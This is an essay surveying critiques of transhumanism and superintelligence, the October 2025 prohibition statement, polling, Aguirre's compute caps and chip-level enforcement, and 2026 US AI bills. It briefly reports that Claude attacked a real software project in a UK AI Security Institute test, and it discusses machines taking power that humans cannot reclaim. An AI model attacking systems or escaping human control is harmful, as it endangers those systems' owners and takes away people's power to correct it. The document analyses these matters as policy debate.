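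Gebru and Torres trace the TESCREAL bundle to the Anglo-American eugenics movement. Jaiswal's summary, *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2025), follows them in dividing eugenics into two waves. The first tried to improve the human stock by controlling who had children, while the second, late in the twentieth century, hoped to do it with genetic engineering and left more of the choice to parents. The link is partly biographical, since Julian Huxley, who gave transhumanism its name, was also president of the British Eugenics Society. Globaia's *A field guide to the ideologies behind the AGI race* explains Gebru and Torres's paper for general readers. A companion page repeats the paper's point that Bostrom once included "dysgenic pressures" in a list of existential risks. He meant the possibility that less intelligent people would have more children, though he did not think it urgent.

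An idea can have disreputable origins and still be right, so a historical link to eugenics does not by itself refute transhumanist ideas. The (criticism) applies most strongly to successionism. Eugenicists ranked people by supposed ability and concluded that the world would be better with fewer of those at the bottom. Someone who ranks minds by capability and puts the whole human race at the bottom is reasoning in much the same way. The criticism has less force against Hughes, who would give the enhanced and the unenhanced the same rights, or against people who simply want a cure for ageing.

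The paper's other main argument is about safety. According to the abstract on the Center for Genetics and Society's website, engineers can test a system with a specific purpose but cannot properly test an undefined one such as AGI. The makers of a program that looks for tumours in X-rays can count its mistakes, because they know what kind of input it will receive and there is a right answer. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans "at most economically valuable work". Nobody can list every situation such a system will face, or say what would count as a mistake in each.

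This is right about guarantees, but it goes too far if it means that tests are useless. The UK AI Security Institute learned something important when Claude attacked a real software project. Testers can find particular faults in a general system, but they can't certify that there are no others. Yudkowsky reached nearly the same conclusion from the opposite direction. Gebru and Torres want developers to build well-scoped systems instead, much as Karnofsky, Wood and other supposed members of the bundle have proposed. Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025), who cite the paper, add that making AGI the field's goal makes it harder to choose research goals for good reasons.

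O'Sullivan (2025), in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, makes a more political version of the critique. He argues that talk of superintelligence casts AI companies as humanity's reluctant guardians and draws attention away from people whom AI already harms, such as warehouse workers under constant electronic surveillance. He thinks the talk favours minimal regulation, and some of it does. But he also complains that the American and British governments focused on the largest models, and that focus is unlikely to help the companies that own them. Nor would any AI company profit from MIRI's treaty.

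### Replies to the critique

In their essay "Conspiracy Theories, Left Futurism, and the Attack on TESCREAL", James Hughes and Eli Sennesh, a postdoctoral researcher at Vanderbilt University, accuse critics on the left of inventing a conspiracy by grouping philosophies that contradict one another. Both men are on the left themselves and want the left to have a hopeful account of technology. They returned to the subject in Bungacast's *Are we living in fast times* (2025), where the topics included the limits of "bourgeois futurism" and what might replace it.

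"Conspiracy" is too strong a word, because Gebru and Torres are writing about shared ideas, and Globaia notes that many people who work on AI don't know how close they are to those ideas. The complaint about contradictions is better, since the label covers Hughes, More and Yudkowsky, and nobody could use it to predict what any of them thinks a government should do.

Brennan's *The “TESCREAL” Bungle* is fairer to the critics than most of those who reject the term. Yudkowsky wants to halt AI research and Andreessen wants to speed it up, but both assume that human minds are not unique, that the future will soon become very strange, and that humanity's descendants should spread among the stars. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats, who would look very similar to a medieval peasant. The acronym helps outsiders see these shared assumptions, but it misleads when Torres treats anyone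 who holds one of the beliefs as holding them all. Plenty of effective altruists worry about AI without wanting to become posthuman. In Mindplex, the writer R. U. Sirius, who has been around the movement for decades, also doubts that many people accept all the beliefs. Torres (2023), in *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, could counter that Andreessen had put the word "TESCREAList" in his Twitter profile.

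Brennan also points out that Torres supports a moratorium on AI research, possibly a permanent one, but condemns Yudkowsky for being willing to enforce one with military strikes. Brennan does not know how Torres would enforce a moratorium without at least the threat of force. This is a fair question, but a country can enforce a ban within its borders with police and fines, and the largest developers are in only a few countries.

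### Ruled by benevolent machines

By late 2026 the argument had shifted from machines replacing people to machines running a world in which people survive. Scott Alexander, an influential blogger from the rationalist community, wrote in an open letter to the psychologist Steven Pinker that banning smarter-than-human AI forever would condemn humanity to "a permanent civilizational childhood or an early grave". He prefers the plan in *AI 2040*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and other AI safety researchers, which gives scientists time to solve alignment first. According to Torres, the scenario ends with people willingly handing over all power to trustworthy machines.

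Torres calls both Alexander and Yudkowsky "pro-extinctionist." The word suits someone who would be glad to see humans disappear, but it is misleading for people whose main aim is to stop machines from killing everyone, even if they hope that some humans will later choose to become something else. Torres is more persuasive in arguing that advocates of a handover have given little thought to how the world would get from human rule to machine rule when nearly everybody objects. Torres asks whether the attempt might start a war, but stresses that this is a prediction and that they themselves advocate only debate and persuasion.

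This is close to de Garis's forecast, which also sets a small group of builders against everybody else. Torres says that roughly all of the 8.3 billion people alive oppose machines taking over, whereas about half of de Garis's listeners voted to build artilects. Neither figure is reliable. Torres offers no survey, and people who attend a lecture on godlike machines are not a representative sample of humanity. De Garis also asked about building the machines, and some who voted yes might not have wanted to obey them.

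*Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) describes what the science writer Ruxandra Teslo heard after moving to San Francisco. An employee of a large AI company calmly told her that he expected a machine to rule humanity permanently. He would have preferred another outcome, but he could see no other once superintelligence existed, and he thought this one was better than everyone dying. She soon found that many people around her regarded such a "handover" as one of the good outcomes. She had also overheard people say they wouldn't mind if all humans disappeared, provided something better took their place, though she thinks few hold this view. She believes Musk has made his peace with it.

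Teslo's main argument is against the good outcome, in which people would become the "comfortably maintained inhabitants" of a civilisation whose direction they no longer decided. She cannot see what democracy would mean there, at what point most of humanity would have consented to such a civilisation, or how people would still be useful to one another. Alexander has written that if people built a godlike AI and were satisfied that it was fully aligned, they might ask it to arrange the world as it saw fit, but Teslo doubts that anyone could ever be satisfied of its alignment.

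A defender of handover could reply, as Sutton told Patel, that most people already have little say in how the world is run. But voters can remove a government, and dictators eventually die. A defender might also argue that a machine with truly human values would respect people's wish to govern themselves and return as much control as they wanted. If it did, and people could really overrule it, they would have handed over little, but if they could not, any mistake about its values would be permanent and they would depend entirely on its goodwill.

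Ordinary safety regulation would not prevent this, because a licensing office that tested whether a machine was likely to harm anyone might approve a benevolent ruler. Teslo's worry calls for rules that limit what authority people may give a machine, however well it behaves. Legislators could require that humans make certain decisions, such as those about war or elections, and keep a working means of taking back any power they delegate. Such rules would be easiest to pass while people still make the decisions without help. Later, officials who ignored the machine's advice would often do worse than those who followed it, and voters might see no reason to keep them in office.

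## The campaign to prohibit superintelligence and the defence of human nature

In the early 2000s the best-known critics of transhumanism worried more about drugs and genetic engineering than about machines. They thought that technology should not remake human nature, even if it could do so safely. In October 2025 religious leaders and conservatives with similar concerns joined AI researchers in asking governments to prohibit superintelligence.

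### The case for leaving human nature alone

In 2004 the magazine *Foreign Policy* asked eight intellectuals which idea would most threaten human welfare if people embraced it. The political scientist Francis Fukuyama chose transhumanism and argued that it might harm equality first. When Thomas Jefferson wrote in 1776 that all men are created equal, women and black people were not included. Advanced societies slowly came to accept that being human entitles a person to equal rights. Fukuyama thinks these rights rest on an essence that all humans share, which matters far more than differences in colour, beauty or intelligence. He asks what rights people who alter that essence would claim over those they leave behind, and whether anyone could realistically choose not to follow them.

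Fukuyama also argued that human virtues and vices are inseparable, so nobody could predict the result of changing one trait. He claimed that people who never felt jealousy would never feel love, and that people without aggression could not defend themselves. Yudkowsky similarly argues that leaving a single human value out of a machine could ruin the rest. Both arguments are reasons for caution, though Fukuyama gives no evidence for his psychological claims.

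Leon Kass, who chaired President George W. Bush's bioethics council, thought that the usual objections to enhancement missed the point. In a lecture, Kass (2003) said that enhancements would still make him uneasy if they were safe, fair and freely chosen. It would matter to him, for instance, if a woman loved him only because she had taken a drug that imitated love. He compared people who demand equal access to dehumanising technology to diners who complain that the food is contaminated and the portions are too small. Bailey quotes Kass as calling the limited length of life "a blessing for every individual, whether he knows it or not". Bailey reports that Fukuyama, asked whether a government may tell its citizens that they have to die, answered "Absolutely." People who find mortality a blessing can refuse treatment, but their view is no reason to withhold it from those who disagree.

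The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas feared that people who knew someone had programmed their genes might feel less free, and that they and their designers could no longer meet as equals. In *The Case Against Perfection*, the political philosopher Michael Sandel (2004) rejects the argument about freedom, because no child chooses its genes anyway. He objects instead to the "drive to mastery". He argues that people who regard their talents as gifts have reason to be humble and to share their good fortune, while people who chose their talents would take all the credit and all the blame. For example, a coach who now blames a basketball player for standing in the wrong place might one day blame him for being short.

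Sandel uses health insurance to illustrate the loss of solidarity. If tests could predict everyone's future health, people with good genes would leave the insurance pool and premiums for the rest would rise sharply. But in this example the loss is caused by prediction, not enhancement, and a government can prevent it by requiring everyone to join.

### Bostrom's answer

Bostrom replied to Fukuyama the same year, and his *In Defense of Posthuman Dignity* (2005) also argued against Kass and Habermas. He distinguishes dignity as moral status, meaning a right to basic respect, from dignity as excellence, which some people have more of than others. He thinks posthumans could have both. He says Fukuyama treats moral recognition as if there were a fixed amount of it, so that giving some to posthumans would take it from somebody else. Western societies gave full status to women and to men without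 property without taking it from anyone else.

Fukuyama and Bostrom describe the same history of expanding rights but disagree about why it went well. If people extended equal rights because they recognised a common humanity, as Fukuyama believes, the same reasoning may not apply to beings who lack it. Bostrom shows that the group with equal rights can grow, but he doesn't say what would keep it united afterwards. He leaves foetuses and people with late-stage Alzheimer's disease as borderline cases to settle separately, although by his own account Fukuyama was worried about infants and the mentally disabled. Fukuyama's rule protects every human automatically, but anyone who bases rights on mental capacities has to explain why their rule protects every human too.

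Bostrom is more convincing against Kass's reverence for what nature gives, since nature also gives people malaria, dementia and a capacity for genocide. Kass had warned that mastery over human nature would end in the drugged contentment of *Brave New World*. Bostrom answers that the characters in Aldous Huxley's novel are not posthumans, because their rulers deliberately stunted their minds. This is a good reply about enhancement, but it doesn't address a future in which superintelligent machines look after ordinary people, who could turn into what Kass called "a contented cow" without anyone altering their brains.

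Bostrom argues, against Habermas, that children with chosen genes have as much freedom as children with random ones, and more if the chosen genes make them healthier or cleverer. He adds that people in the 1970s wrongly predicted that children conceived in laboratories would suffer when they learned of it. But those children's parents had chosen to have a child, not what sort of child to have, so the comparison mostly doesn't answer Habermas's point about equality between designer and designed.

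Three bioethicists, George Annas, Lori Andrews and Rosario Isasi, had predicted that posthumans might enslave or slaughter everyone else. Bostrom replies that the tallest 90 per cent of people could already gang up on the shortest tenth, but do not, because laws protect people whatever their abilities. He makes an exception for beings so capable that one or a few of them could take over the planet, and says that superintelligent machines might raise this concern within a few decades. He again demands that their makers show, before launching them, that doing so is safer than the alternative. His defence therefore does not cover superintelligence, since laws restrain the tall partly because everyone else together could stop them, and nobody could stop such a machine.

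### The Vatican on transhumanism and AI

The Catholic Church took up both subjects in 2026. In March its theological advisory body, the International Theological Commission, published *Quo Vadis, Humanitas?* (2026), which sets a Christian account of human beings against transhumanism and posthumanism. Pope Leo XIV approved the text (Esparza, 2026). According to Mares (2026), the commission warned that people who trust technology completely risk replacing the living God with a "virtual God".

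Leo's first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas*, followed on 25 May. He had signed it on the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*, the encyclical by Leo XIII that founded modern Catholic teaching on labour and capital. Axios' *5 ways Pope Leo says AI could warp humanity* (2026) summarises his warning that the AI race could become a new Tower of Babel, concentrating power, weakening truth and reducing people to data. He also called on the world to "disarm" AI. *In first encyclical, Pope Leo urges world to 'disarm' AI* (2026), from the US Conference of Catholic Bishops (USCCB), reports that Christopher Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, spoke at the launch.

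The charge of idolatry gives people who don't believe in God no reason to fear superintelligence, but the complaint about concentrated power doesn't depend on religious belief, and Hughes makes it from the left. The idolatry charge also fits some transhumanists much better than others. De Garis said that building godlike machines would satisfy a religious impulse. Bostrom and More mostly want people to stop dying, and the Church also works to prevent death in the many hospitals it runs.

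### The Statement on Superintelligence

On 22 October 2025, as Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reported, the Future of Life Institute published its *Statement on Superintelligence*. The institute, a non-profit that works on the risks of powerful technologies, had also organised the open letter of March 2023. The statement calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in". Its introduction lists the loss of human dignity among the dangers, along with unemployment, lost freedoms and extinction.

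*Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) lists signatories who agree on little besides the need for a prohibition. They include the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, five Nobel laureates, and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. Steve Bannon, a former strategist for Donald Trump, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser, also signed. Religious signatories include the evangelical leaders Johnnie Moore and Walter Kim, and Paolo Benanti, who advises the Pope on AI. By July 2026 the number of signatories had reached 71,390, including 5,000 from another campaign group's petition.

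Russell said that the proposal was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures, but its two conditions make it a moratorium that could last forever. The statement doesn't specify how many scientists make a consensus, which public has to agree, who would decide that both conditions had been met, or how the prohibition would be enforced. In *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz still thought it was useful, because it let people discover how many others shared their view. He expected that any reasonable version of the prohibition would hardly affect AI development for the next few years.

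Whether he was right depends on how superintelligence is defined. The statement describes it as significantly outperforming all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks, while the institute's announcement refers only to "most cognitive tasks". A machine could meet the looser definition years before the stricter one, so a legislator would have to choose between them.

### What Americans told the pollsters

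The institute released a poll alongside the statement, with the method described in Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025). The firm questioned 2,000 American adults online between 29 September and 5 October 2025 and weighted the answers to match the population. The margin of error was 2.2 percentage points. Respondents first read a description of "superhuman AI", which said that supporters expected enormous benefits, that critics warned of extreme risks, and that many researchers thought such AI could follow expert-level AI within months or even weeks.

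The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) highlights three results. Only 5 per cent supported what it calls the status quo of fast, unregulated development, 73 per cent supported strong regulation, and 64 per cent wanted no superhuman AI until someone had proved it safe and controllable, or wanted none ever. As Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* points out, the last figure combines 34 per cent who would wait for proof with 30 per cent who would never allow it. (Transformer's publisher receives money from the institute.)

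Five per cent of respondents chose to develop the technology "as quickly as possible". Others wanted it to go ahead through normal business processes, which could equally describe the status quo. Together, the two groups made up 16 per cent. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, said that 95 per cent of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence. His figure included everyone who had not chosen the fastest option, including people who were unsure.

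Seventy-three per cent of respondents approved of "slow, heavily regulated" development, and 12 per cent opposed it. But respondents could approve of several approaches, even contradictory ones. Among people who work in AI, 52 per cent supported unrestricted development and even more supported heavy regulation, so at least some must have backed both. The questions about risk used a double negative, asking whether each danger was a good reason *not* to develop the technology. Nearly a quarter of respondents called human extinction a bad reason not to develop it, and some of them probably misread the question.

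The broad result doesn't depend on these details. In an AP-NORC poll of October 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 64 per cent said AI was developing too fast and 8 per cent said too slowly. The institute's survey also found that people who knew more about AI were more cautious. Of those who scored highest on a test of their knowledge of what AI can already do, 72 per cent wanted superhuman AI delayed or forbidden, compared with 49 per cent of those who scored lowest.

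Judging by the poll, the statement's second condition would also be hard to meet. If someone proved superintelligence safe, and the 34 per cent who were waiting for proof joined the 16 per cent already in favour, support would reach half. A strong majority would also have to include people who had been ambivalent, unsure or firmly opposed.

Transhumanists can take some comfort that 58 per cent of respondents called ending disease, ageing and death a good reason to build superhuman AI, while 22 per cent called it a bad one. Support for using expert-level AI to cure diseases was much higher, at 83 per cent.

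### Aguirre's gates

Seven months before the statement, Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, published a far more detailed plan, *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025). He says the danger comes from combining autonomy (carrying out long tasks without much human oversight), generality (handling tasks that nobody specifically trained the system for) and intelligence (matching human experts). A self-driving car has autonomy, and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, has intelligence. Aguirre would regulate systems according to how many of these properties they have. Developers would often have to submit a safety case (a reasoned argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough).

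| Type of system | Required before training | Required before release |
|---|---|---|
| Weak in all three | Nothing | Nothing |
| Strong in one | Nothing | Possibly a safety case, depending on the use |
| Strong in two | Registration | An approved safety case and independent audits |
| Strong in all three | Official approval of a safety plan | Guarantees of control and limited risk, with a permanent off-switch |
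| Over either computing limit | Prohibited | Prohibited |

Only the last row contains an outright prohibition. Developers could not train a system with more than 10^27 operations, or run one at more than 10^20 operations a second. The speed limit equals about 100,000 H100 chips, which at full efficiency would take 116 days to reach the training limit. Systems strong in all three properties would be legal in principle. Aguirre expects companies to avoid them because the companies would be liable for any harm, even without negligence, and their executives could face criminal charges in the worst cases. A company could escape the stricter liability by showing that its system was weak, narrow or passive.

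Only a few firms make the most advanced chips, so Aguirre would build enforcement into the hardware. A chip could refuse to work with chips not on an approved list, or stop unless a regulator kept renewing its permission. It could also prove roughly where it was. Light travels 300 kilometres in a thousandth of a second, so a chip that answers a coded signal within two thousandths of a second must be less than 300 kilometres from the sender. The United States would impose a pause first and press other countries to match it, but could end the pause if they refused. An agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency would later oversee an international agreement.

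Aguirre set the training limit above anything trained by March 2025, and a thousand times higher than the limit in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty. The limit now looks generous. The estimated computing used to train OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is just under it, although Aguirre would also count the computing used by other models to produce training data. He acknowledges that better algorithms will weaken any fixed limit, and cites a study in which the computing needed for a given performance in image recognition fell 2.5-fold a year. At that rate, a developer in 2028 could do with about 6 × 10^25 operations what took 10^27 in 2025. His agency could lower the limits to compensate, but it might have to rely mainly on the three-property test. That test also has a weakness, since a very general and capable system may, as he concedes, be hard to keep from becoming autonomous.

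He is also much more pessimistic about control than the statement suggests. He compares a person commanding a superintelligence to a fern running General Motors, and says the impossibility of controlling one "approaches a mathematical fact". If he is right, scientists will never agree that anyone can build a controllable one, so the prohibition his institute asked for would be permanent relinquishment. He still hopes that entirely different methods might produce a machine with provable safety properties.

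### "Full speed ahead"

Three days after the statement appeared, Mindplex published a transhumanist reply, *The misguided crusade against superintelligence* (2025). It notes that companies ignored the open letter of 2023 and predicts that they will ignore this statement too, because too much money and military power depend on AI. It argues that a Western ban would push research to China, rogue states and criminal gangs, and that only a good superintelligence could protect against a bad one. The article also endorses the belief that giving birth to superintelligent "mind children" is humanity's cosmic duty, and expresses trust that "the universe will provide", which the theological commission would probably regard as misplaced faith.

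The failure of the 2023 letter shows that companies won't stop just because someone asks them to. It is much weaker evidence that a law would fail, since the letter bound nobody. The warning about China is a serious objection to a ban in one country, but Aguirre and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute both want China inside the agreement. The article recommends "international cooperation, and robust governance" instead of prohibition. If rival governments can cooperate on governing superintelligence, they may be able to cooperate on not building it.

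Criminal gangs are an unlikely threat at present. A gang with a thousand H100s would need almost 32 years to reach Aguirre's training limit. But if algorithms improved 2.5-fold a year for five years, the same gang could train an equally capable system in about four months. The outlaw argument gets stronger the longer a ban lasts, unless governments also control smaller groups of chips. Libertarian transhumanists dislike such tighter control most of all. Gangs could also steal a finished model, which is easier if companies are racing to make more of them.

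The proposal to build a good superintelligence before someone builds a hostile one assumes that somebody knows how to do it. A developer who could reliably make a good one would already have met the statement's first condition. Without that knowledge, rushing to build a superintelligence for defence is as dangerous as rushing to build a hostile one.

The argument about benefits is stronger, and Aguirre takes it seriously. He thinks that tools without all three properties could provide nearly everything people want from AI, but concedes that immortality and a cure for all diseases will take longer, which he calls "a real cost". He argues that people lose little by waiting, since almost everyone will still enjoy the rewards later. This is untrue for the people who would die during a long wait, though better medical tools would save some of them. Aguirre is more convincing when he says that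 a cure for ageing is of little use to someone who dies in a war over AI.

People who believe in a cosmic duty to create mind children ask that their voices count too. Their voices do count under the requirement of public buy-in. They would have to persuade their fellow citizens, and they are free to try under a prohibition.

### Bills and pacing plans in December 2026

The campaign has continued since the statement. In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, Miotti (2026) urged governments in September not to wait for "another warning shot". That month Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in the US Congress. Other legislators have proposed three bills that would regulate AI instead. Transformer compared them in December in *The strongest AI bills yet*. All three would create a regulator within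 the Commerce Department with power to evaluate models and block dangerous ones. None of the four bills has become law.

| Proposal | Main measures |
|---|---|
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Outlaw superintelligence and systems with listed "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development, create a Department of Artificial Intelligence |
| FRONTIER Act | A federal regulator, but no binding federal safety standards |
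| MONITOR Act | Official approval before the release of an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government evaluators inside companies, liability for models' unintended actions against others, possible limits on how fast capabilities grow |
| AI Futures Project | A verified slowdown by the United States and China that delays superintelligence to 2040 |
| Dario Amodei | Outside testing, government power to block risky training, and 60 to 90 days' wait before a much stronger model helps to build the next |

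The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act is the proposal most exposed to transhumanist objections. It would bind only one country, so the warning about research moving abroad applies in full. A general pause would also stop work on systems that might speed up medicine. More told Wood in 2023 that he feared a central "Department of AI", and the bill's text includes one in almost those words. According to the headline of a November 2026 *Reason* article, the bill would criminalise today's AI. Kurzweil objected to this kind of vagueness in the 2023 letter. Casar has since given priority to a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement (AI that builds better AI). Fewer cures would be lost under that ban, but inspectors would have to see inside laboratories to enforce it.

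The three regulatory bills would let companies keep developing AI, so they would give researchers less reason to leave the country and delay medicine much less than a prohibition would. More's objections about over-cautious and captured regulators still apply. The MONITOR Act also reverses the burden of proof he favours, because developers would need permission before release. That rule applies only at release, a gap that matters more to Aguirre. He warns that once someone has built a dangerous system, there will be great pressure to use it and thieves will want to steal it, so a rule at release comes too late. The SAFE AI Act is closer to More's position in one respect, because it would make developers pay for the harm they do, as he has always wanted. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

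The AI Futures Project, a non-profit research group, answers the objection about China by centring its plan on a deal with China. Axios' *First look* describes the proposal, whose six authors include Daniel Kokotajlo. Several companies in several countries would develop AI slowly and publish everything about their work except the models' weights. This openness would let outsiders check for cheating and unsafe methods, but it would also give better algorithms to anyone outside the agreement, which would make the outlaw problem worse.

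The plan could lead to many avoidable deaths. If superintelligence could end all death in 2026, delaying it until 2040 would allow roughly 870 million people to die, between 10 and 11 per cent of those now alive. In practice the delay would cause far fewer deaths, because superintelligence would probably arrive some years from now and its medicine later still. Even so, Bostrom's argument about the dying is strongest against this proposal, and his worry that a temporary pause could become permanent also applies to it.

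On the same extreme assumption, Amodei's wait would lead to far fewer deaths. Even five consecutive waits of 90 days would lead to the deaths of less than 1 per cent of people now alive. Amodei opposes a general pause, and set out his scheme in November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Musk and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind had backed his earlier call for a slowdown. More's warning about capture fits his plan better. According to the December Axios article *AI leaders beg*, David Sacks, who advises President Trump, described the plan as capture. The suspicion is reasonable, because large companies can afford evaluators and paperwork more easily than new rivals can. But a power to block training would first affect the companies with the most advanced models, including Amodei's.
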